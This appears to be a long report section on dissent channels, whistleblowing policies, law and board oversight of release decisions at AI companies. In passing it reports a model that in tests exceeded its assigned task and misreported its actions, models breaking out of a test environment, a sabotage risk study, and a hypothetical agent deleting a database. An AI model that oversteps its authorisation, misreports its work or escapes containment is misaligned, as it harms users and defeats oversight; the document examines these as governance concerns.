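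Case histories can show how critics were ignored or heeded, for example that nobody had to answer the Israeli office's notes, or that NASA postponed a launch because engineers were not satisfied. They can't show how often standing critics prevent disasters, because historians look for the critic after a disaster but seldom after an ordinary week. *Devil's Advocate* also questions whether it makes sense to count how often such an office is right. An office may be worth its budget if it gets analysts to correct their drafts, even if it has issued few famous warnings.

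### Tests of structured analysis

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Apart from the laboratory tests of devil's advocates, most of the relevant experiments concern analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst disregards evidence that fits every explanation, however impressive it looks, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most in its favour.

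A table for Gaza might have had one column for "training for show" and another for "preparing to invade". Frequent drills fit both, so they would have done little on their own to show which was right. Analysts would have needed evidence that fitted only one, such as Hamas moving its big annual exercise from December to September in 2023. But the method can't test an explanation that nobody puts in the table. Kuperwasser says that Israeli analysts did use it occasionally and that they had ruled out a large ground attack from Gaza.

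In a test that David Mandel and colleagues published in 2018, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, a problem with a mathematically correct answer. Half had just been trained in the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. Martha Whitesmith's experiments, published as a book in 2020, found no reliable reduction in confirmation bias. An earlier American study did find a reduction, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work.

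An invented tribe is a poor stand-in for Hamas, and an exercise that supplies all the possible answers can't test whether a method helps people think of a new one. Even so, the results are discouraging for a technique that agencies have taught for decades. Hanauer and Connell are more hopeful, and think training in such techniques would have equipped Israeli analysts to argue against the official view. They cite a RAND Corporation finding that American reports using structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. A broader range is useful, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate, and the analysts who chose to use the techniques may have been more open-minded to begin with.

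According to the same RAND study, American agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques, although they used them more and more. An agency could run such an evaluation fairly easily by randomly choosing which of its routine forecasts went to a devil's advocate before publication, then comparing the accuracy of the two groups a year later. Mandel's team found one method that clearly worked. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

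## Dissent channels inside AI companies

Averaging people's estimates helps only if someone has asked for them. An engineer at an AI company may think a new model needs more testing but have no part in the meeting where executives decide to release it. How much the company's reporting rules help her depends on the kind of complaint she has.

Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires two rounds of tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a manager skips the second. An engineer can report the breach, and an investigator can settle the matter by comparing the rule with what the manager did. But if the framework leaves the number of rounds to management, and the executives decide that one is enough, they haven't broken a rule. If the engineer thinks they are wrong, someone has to weigh her reasons against theirs.

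Companies tend to put both complaints under one heading, such as "whistleblowing" or "raising concerns". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, separates them in the survey behind its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which asks whether companies' policies cover violations of the law, violations of their own safety frameworks, and credible safety concerns that may not involve a violation of any specific policy. The two companies that have published the most give quite different answers.

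| Complaint | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke the law | Investigation, with an update within 30 days | Separate policies, unpublished as of December 2025 |
| Someone broke the company's safety framework | Investigation if the breach was intentional, otherwise a less formal review | Investigation, a written record and a quarterly update to the board |
| A permitted decision seems unsafe | Less formal review with no deadline | Staff feedback on periodic risk reports, which the board sees after executives have decided |

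### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm its customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in testing and launch procedures, weak safeguards against misuse, and new risks from more capable models. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention, and doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule.

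The line between a safety concern and misconduct is less clear. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, but it also lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern. The category determines how formally the company will treat the engineer's report, and it seems to depend on whether the manager skipped the test on purpose, which she usually can't know.

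OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and held a meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, because no company could reopen every decision that someone disliked. But members of a closed group nearly always think they have had a meaningful debate. An engineer who knows something the executives don't should speak up even if the executives debated the decision well.

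OpenAI prefers that employees raise concerns in ordinary meetings. If that fails, or they are uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team directly or through its Integrity Line, which lets them stay anonymous and still exchange messages. Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. OpenAI says the review is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision "based on sufficient information", and that it isn't a formal investigation.

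Such a review could work well if the executives have never heard her evidence. It will help much less if they have heard it and misjudged it, because Compliance can conclude that the right people are already handling the matter. OpenAI also doesn't specify who the experts are, and if they come from the team that ran the tests, they will be reviewing their own work.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring special circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns. It promises to tell the employee when the review has ended, but not to give reasons. So if a manager demotes an engineer for raising a safety concern about a model, her complaint about the demotion is treated as a misconduct report and falls under the 30-day target, while her original warning still has no deadline.

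OpenAI's policy does not guarantee that the board will hear about a concern. Compliance may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The board's Audit Committee may hear about serious misconduct. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) likewise says only that certain issues may go to the Audit Committee.

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal and subtler punishments, such as isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wants to punish a critic will probably describe the punishment as one of these.

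The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, assessed the revised Raising Concerns Policy two weeks after OpenAI published it. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier AI company. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

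The new deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure, so for safety concerns, AIWI was too generous in counting them among the major improvements. Its criticisms are more useful for judging the policy as a dissent channel. It found no right of appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and no commitment to report how often people use the system. It also couldn't tell how independent Compliance is from the executives.

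AIWI based all this on the document, and OpenAI may do more in practice than it promises in writing. An employee deciding whether to risk her job, however, must rely mainly on those promises. AIWI sensibly advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious. But people won't hire a lawyer over an early doubt about a test, and early doubts are the easiest for a company to act on.

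### Anthropic and the companies that publish less

In December 2025, Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) stressed that the procedure did not cover other kinds of misconduct. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer.

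The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains firmer commitments. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. That member could also be a company executive, so the rule doesn't guarantee that an outsider will receive the report.

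For breaches, this is a better guarantee than OpenAI's, because no compliance officer decides whether to tell the board that a report exists. But it doesn't help the engineer whose executives chose to run one round of tests, because that decision isn't a breach.

A dissenting employee's best route at Anthropic is probably the feedback that the company collects on its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they approve a report. They then send the feedback and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, so many informed readers could spot a mistake.

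This comes closer to a dissent channel than anything in OpenAI's policy, since criticism has to reach people above the executives. But it reaches them after the executives have decided, and nobody has to answer each critic. Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, so the process may not cover an objection to next week's release.

AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published their whistleblowing policies only in fragments or not at all. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when asked whether they would publish theirs. It also reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company.

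The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google the highest average, 4.9 out of 10, followed by OpenAI at 4.8, Anthropic at 4.7, Meta at 2.2 and xAI at 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to matter, and the scores predate Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's new policy. Google did well on whom its policy protects and on explaining outside reporting, where it scored 10, but it scored only 2 for making the policy accessible, which limits the policy's use to contractors who can't find it.

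### What has changed since the "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, the signatories complained that companies stifled criticism and had retaliated against people who spoke out. A few weeks earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned.

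The letter asked companies to drop such agreements and to let current and former staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It also asked them not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI has since removed the equity condition, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026). Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. OpenAI has an anonymous line, opened shortly before the letter, and expressly allows staff to contact regulators without telling the company.

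Neither company's published rules name an independent organisation that can receive concerns, and OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that a concern will reach its board. OpenAI's policy covers contractors and interns but not former employees, except where European law requires their protection. Former employees often have the least to fear from speaking, so a company that wants to hear bad news should make it easy for them to report it.

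### The law

California has gone further than the companies on the worst dangers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report the danger inside the company or to the state's attorney general, even if nobody has broken any other law.

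The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel. AIWI lists several duties that OpenAI's policy does not mention, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. OpenAI must carry out these duties regardless.

The engineer who tests models for help with biological weapons would therefore have a legal right to updates on her concern if she reasonably thought the danger was that severe, but a colleague in marketing who had seen the same results might not. AIWI thinks OpenAI may be treating all its employees as covered, because the company lets everyone use the channel. The Act doesn't help someone who objects to a lesser danger. An employee can also receive monthly updates without anyone answering her argument.

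European law covers more people but depends more on someone having broken a rule. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026. It protects former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as staff. An organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can report directly to a public authority and, in limited cases, go to the press, for example when nobody has taken appropriate action in time.

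A disagreement with management doesn't by itself show a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks to society, so an engineer could argue that a badly inadequate test breaks that duty. Even then, the company could release the model long before the three months ran out.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it by January 2026, when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy. Transformer had judged it unlikely to pass soon, partly because the Trump administration was focused on stopping states from regulating AI.

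Federal law can encourage people to bypass their employers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law with strong whistleblower protections, does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only inside their company. An employee who suspects that her AI company has misled investors about safety is therefore better protected under that law if she also tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

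### Why staff go outside

Transformer's article, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually go to the press last. Most have raised the problem informally more than once, and almost all have then tried an official channel. This is good evidence that bad channels produce leaks, but it doesn't show how often channels fail, because a journalist doesn't meet the people whose employers fixed the problem.

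Fear probably keeps others from trying. AIWI has interviewed current and former insiders, and its *AI Companies* reports that many don't know, understand or trust their company's system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it rather than outright dismissal. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these interviews show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

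AIWI also points out that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involve people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start inside, so this figure alone doesn't prove that internal channels are dangerous. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first reported internally. If those award winners were typical of all whistleblowers, people who start inside would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who don't ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) = 6.3). They may well not be typical, so the real ratio is uncertain. But some difference is plausible, because a manager can't punish a whistleblower he doesn't know about.

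The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows why access to the board needs protection too. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and he later shared it with some directors. He says he received a formal warning for sharing it and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure and said he had leaked information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a rule that any employee may write to a director would at least have settled whether he was allowed to send them the memo.

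Other people leave even though they had plenty of access to leaders. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. Like George Ball, he needed the leaders to answer his objections or change their decision. An anonymous hotline would not have helped him, because they already knew what he thought.

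A company's internal dissent channel also can't settle what the whole industry should do. A compliance team can ask whether one model needs another month of testing, but it has no power over how fast competitors move. An employee who thinks everyone should slow down has to persuade governments and rival companies, which is hard to do confidentially. This is probably one reason AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026.

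### Which protections companies could adopt

The easiest protection to add is a named board member who receives safety concerns directly. Anthropic already promises a board recipient for one kind of report. One director with an assistant could probably read all the complaints, though companies may worry about the volume. The State Department receives only about one dissent message a year for every 2,800 American employees. At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 staff would get about two a year, and at ten times that rate it would get about 18.

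Directors have less trouble reading an engineer's dissent than judging it. A director without technical training might ask the executives whether the engineer is right, but they have already decided that she isn't. The director should therefore be able to hire an outside expert without the executives' permission. This idea isn't unusual, since the Future of Life Institute's survey includes a similar power for whistleblowing teams.

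Guaranteeing a reasoned reply by a deadline would take more work. OpenAI could start by extending its two-day and 30-day targets to safety concerns. But 30 days may be far too long for an objection to a planned release, as the State Department's deadline was in Kabul. A company could require the executive responsible for the release to answer such an objection in writing before the release goes ahead. The executive could reply that the danger is small and explain why, so this would not give every employee a veto. Less urgent disputes could go to a panel of people who had no part in the decision, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

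Some employees would misuse this right to hold up projects they disliked. The company could reduce the problem by requiring employees to state in each objection which decision they oppose, their evidence and what would change their minds, and by answering repeated objections together. A low success rate would not be a reason to stop reading the objections, as with the memos of Israel's devil's advocate office.

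Publishing the number of whistleblowing reports takes little effort. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% already published whistleblowing statistics, but it found no major AI company that did. A company with very few reports could publish only a yearly total, to avoid identifying anyone. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes asking Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. As a halfway step, outside reviewers could ask this in every review and publish the answer.

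As at the State Department, a company would need an anonymous survey to tell whether employees filed few reports because they were content or because they were afraid. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. The study suggests that executives shouldn't be ashamed of a high number of reports, but it doesn't prove that reports prevent trouble, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and obey the law.

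Protecting dissenters' jobs and equity is hard. Most American AI employees work under contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time, and much of their pay may be in shares they receive over several years. Suppose an engineer is due $2 million in shares and thinks speaking up carries a 5% chance of losing them. Her expected loss is $100,000, while the benefit of a safer model goes mostly to other people. A statement that the company "does not tolerate retaliation" won't change that calculation much unless she can enforce it in court.

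A company could write protection for dissenters into its employment and share agreements. For example, if it dismissed an employee within a year of her filing a safety report, her shares could keep vesting until an independent arbitrator had ruled on the reason. Some poor performers would file reports to protect themselves, which executives would object to, but the company could still dismiss them and would have to pay only if it couldn't show a good reason. I suspect few companies will offer this without legal pressure because, unlike a policy document, it requires them to give up money and control.

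The remaining protection is letting employees report to someone outside the company when the board doesn't respond. Employees in California can already report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, but they have no outside recipient for lesser dangers that break no law. Companies resist outside reporting mainly because of trade secrets. OpenAI's announcement permits legally protected disclosures but otherwise forbids staff to reveal secrets, and The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against whistleblower provisions on these grounds. Anthropic later supported SB 53, however.

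Companies reasonably worry about leaks, because a competitor could gain a lot from a description of how they train their models. But they already show secrets to outsiders they trust. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report along with other unpublished evidence, and METR published its disagreements without the sensitive details. A similar body could receive an employee's concern under a confidentiality agreement if the board had not answered within, say, 30 days. It would need funding that the company couldn't withdraw and staff who could understand the evidence. It could tell the board and the employee whether the concern was sound, but it couldn't order the company to act.

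## Challenging release and training decisions inside AI companies

Only people inside an AI company can hold back a model, however sound an employee's warning is. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a few executives have most of that power. Specialist groups advise these executives, and directors can overrule them if the directors hear about a problem in time.

### Who decides, who advises and who can stop a release

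| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body must first approve a safety case |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts and internal reviewers | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council |
| Who can block | Leaders; the board and its Safety and Security Committee | The two deciders; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in one special case | The governance body |
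| What the board sees | Briefings on safety tests of major models | Risk Reports, the decisions based on them and staff feedback | General oversight by the board of Alphabet, Google's parent |
| Not public | How often leaders reject the group's advice | Whether the board or the Trust has ever objected | How often the body has refused approval |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards that OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject. When OpenAI created the group in 2023, its members owed their seats to the person they advised, because the chief executive appointed them for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

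When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, CIO Dive reported. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, published that September, announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, as chair, and that executives would brief it on safety tests before major releases. The committee can delay a launch, and when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. This gives the committee a real veto, but its members learn about a model mainly from the executives who want to release it.

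In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

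The change also weakened the position of anyone inside the company who objects. Under the old rule, an engineer could point to a missing safeguard and demand a pause. Now she has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risk is too high. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but the executives make that decision.

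Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board has to approve them. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two executives disagree about a release.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already create. This requirement is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release. But Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether its case relies on the argument heavily enough to require both approvals.

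Anthropic also still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In November 2026, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Whether it now has to delay depends on its own executives' judgment of how far ahead it is and how well its competitors control their risks.

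At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects and advises the teams behind them. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chairs the council (Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*). Co-founder Shane Legg leads a separate council on risks from the most advanced systems. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Before broad deployment, a governance body must approve a safety case, a structured written argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use (ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). Since April 2026, the company has also assessed some risks before a model reaches a critical level (frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

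The companies have published less about who approves a large training run. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the company's highest danger level. This matters because a company can use a model internally for months before deciding whether to sell it.

### Internal audit and "effective challenge"

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed that AI companies copy the "three lines" model that banks and other large firms use to manage risk. The research and product teams form the first line, because they create the risks and have to control them. Safety, security and compliance specialists form the second line, which sets rules, monitors the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to management.

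A failure at Anthropic shows what an auditor might catch. The company uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor could have listed every route into the models and tested each one with a question the filters should block. A premortem or a devil's advocate would probably not have helped much, because the problem was that nobody had checked whether the filters were running everywhere they should.

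Schuett acknowledged that internal audit might cost a lot and add little. Few auditors understand frontier models, and a clean report can reassure directors more than it should. An auditor can confirm that a team ran all the tests its policy requires, but may be unable to judge whether those were the right tests.

Anthropic already has people who do some of this checking. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) assessed whether the company's models might undermine its work, and Anthropic published a signed review by two of their colleagues alongside the report. Anthropic also asks its internal Stress-Testing Team whether the passages it removes from public reports should stay secret. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, which is an odd choice because the report is about whether such models can be trusted. These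 are useful second-line checks, but the human reviewers work for the company's managers. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it follows its policy, but doesn't assign them to a team that reports to the board.

Regulation has moved companies further towards Schuett's proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, each company should make somebody responsible for assuring the board that its risk management works, with support from an internal audit team or an equivalent. The companies have published little about how these teams work or what they have found. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 did not require it to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Anthropic chose Nasdaq, which proposed such a rule in 2013 and then withdrew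 it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends "effective challenge" as a protection against groupthink in the playbook for its AI risk framework. Under effective challenge, experts question important decisions about a system and have the authority and standing to get them changed. The playbook suggests doing this through the three lines of defense, audits and red-teaming.

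The term "effective challenge" comes from banking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks that it depends on the critic's incentives, competence and influence. The advisers at the three AI companies are clearly competent, but their incentives are mixed because they usually own shares and have careers to think about. Their influence ends when the chief executive disagrees with them.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

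On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

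OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't make the decision last. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The independent directors owned no shares, which was meant to let them put OpenAI's mission first, but this didn't help them when nearly all the staff could quit.

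The reaction to the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive doesn't show that a board can't stop a release. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal and found that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry. Most employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive would probably accept a two-month delay to a product.

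Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In her 2025 biography of Altman, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that he told the directors a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved. If this account is right, the directors learned of the discrepancy only because one of them checked. A director who can speak to the testers directly depends less on what the chief executive says.

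OpenAI has never published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders can't judge how far worries about safety contributed to the loss of trust.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking back and didn't always report its actions accurately. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI decided this didn't outweigh the problems.

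According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, OpenAI scrapped the launch after the new model did worse than the old one on two safety evaluations. This is good evidence that test results can stop a planned launch, but much weaker evidence that a dissenter can, because the results gave everyone the same simple reason to wait. An engineer who thought the tests were poor would have a harder time stopping the launch of a model that had passed them all.

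OpenAI also had unusually good reasons to be cautious. It had been under scrutiny since July, when its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It had other products to sell, too. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two models to the GPT-6 family the week before and that a spokesperson said more were coming soon. The decision would have been a harder test if the shelved model had been OpenAI's only new one that year.

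OpenAI hasn't named the two evaluations or said whether it set the passing mark before seeing the results. It also hasn't said who made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether any executive argued for release. The last two details matter most, because a veto is tested only when someone powerful wants to go ahead. Jain said OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for models it gives to users, which leaves open how it uses this one internally.

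Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next big training run from November to January. He said that no safety incident had prompted this (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Smaller research continues, and Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei announced and defended this delay himself, and neither case shows what happens when a chief executive wants to go ahead and his advisers object.

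### An illustration: ten working days before a release

Suppose a company has built a model that carries out long tasks on customers' computers. Its executives decided in advance to release the model only if it goes beyond its instructions in at most 1% of test sessions. It does so in 3 of 440 sessions, or 0.7%, so it passes. The company hasn't announced a launch date. All the figures in this example are invented.

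| Step | Working days | Staff | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private written estimates | 1 | 12 people for 1.5 hours, and a moderator for 3 | 21 |
| Premortem | 2 | 14 people for 2 hours, and the moderator for 4 | 32 |
| Critic prepares the case against release | 3 to 7 | Critic for 40 hours, 2 engineers for 10 each | 60 |
| Written answer to each objection | 8 | 9 answers at 4 hours each, and the critic for 4 | 40 |
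| Decision, with dissent recorded for the board | 9 and 10 | 10 people for 1.5 hours, the critic for 2 more, 2 directors for 2 each | 21 |
| Total | 10 | | 174 |

On the first day, eight decision-makers and four testers each write down the chance that a serious incident will force the company to withdraw the model within 90 days. They send their estimates to a moderator from internal audit. Ten of them give figures between 1% and 5%, one says 20% and a tester says 30%. The average is about 7%, but the moderator is more interested in the tester's estimate. She tells the group how far apart the estimates are without revealing who gave which.

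Before the premortem, the decision-makers write down what would make them postpone the release. Then they and the testers, joined by two people from other projects, imagine that the model has failed badly. A product manager writes that a customer left it running all weekend and came back to find it had deleted a database. He knows that about half of customers' sessions will be this long, and the tester knows that all three violations happened in the 40 longest test sessions, but neither knew that the other's fact mattered.

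The moderator asks the tester to present the case against release as her own view, because she already believes it. The tester calculates that the model exceeded its instructions in 7.5% of long sessions (3 of 40) and in none of the 400 short ones. If half of real sessions are long, the overall rate will be nearer 4% than the 0.7% found across all the test sessions. Three violations is a small number, but if the true rate in long sessions were 1%, the company would see three or more in 40 sessions less than 1% of the time.

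The executive responsible for the release must answer this and the critic's eight other objections in writing. She accepts the main one and limits sessions to two hours until the testers have run another 300 long sessions. She rejects an objection that too few people are on duty at night to handle alarms, arguing that the time limit makes night staffing less urgent. The critic still disagrees. Her dissent and the executive's answer go to two directors on the board's safety committee, who have a day to read both and can delay the launch.

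At $300 an hour, the staff time costs about $52,000. If a bad release would cost the company $100 million, the procedure pays for itself if it prevents one bad release in about 1,900 uses. Delay could cost far more. If a week's delay costs $50 million in sales, the company should start the procedure while the last routine tests are still running. Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, so the procedure's ten working days would fit before that internal use.

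The example is arranged so that the critic has found something important. Most objections will be weaker. No experiment has tested these five steps together, and they can't help much if all twelve people write down 2%.

### Competition, money and shared beliefs

Executives can answer almost any objection by saying that a less careful competitor will release first. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them. But in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that they could stop something. Anthropic's shares even rose on the news of its delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though share prices move for many reasons. Competition is a much better argument against waiting a year than against waiting two weeks. An executive who relies on it should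 have to write down which competitor she means and what harm a short delay would do.

Critics need access to everything the decision-makers have seen, and secrecy makes it harder for staff to combine what they know. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. This is a reasonable precaution against spies, but the person who could spot a mistake may never see the relevant page.

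Equity can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens to take their shares away, because a delay may lower the share price. Releasing a model that causes a disaster could cost a shareholder much more, but the disaster is uncertain and may come after she has sold her shares, while investors notice a delay immediately. So at least some of the directors who can block a release should own no shares, like the members of Anthropic's Trust.

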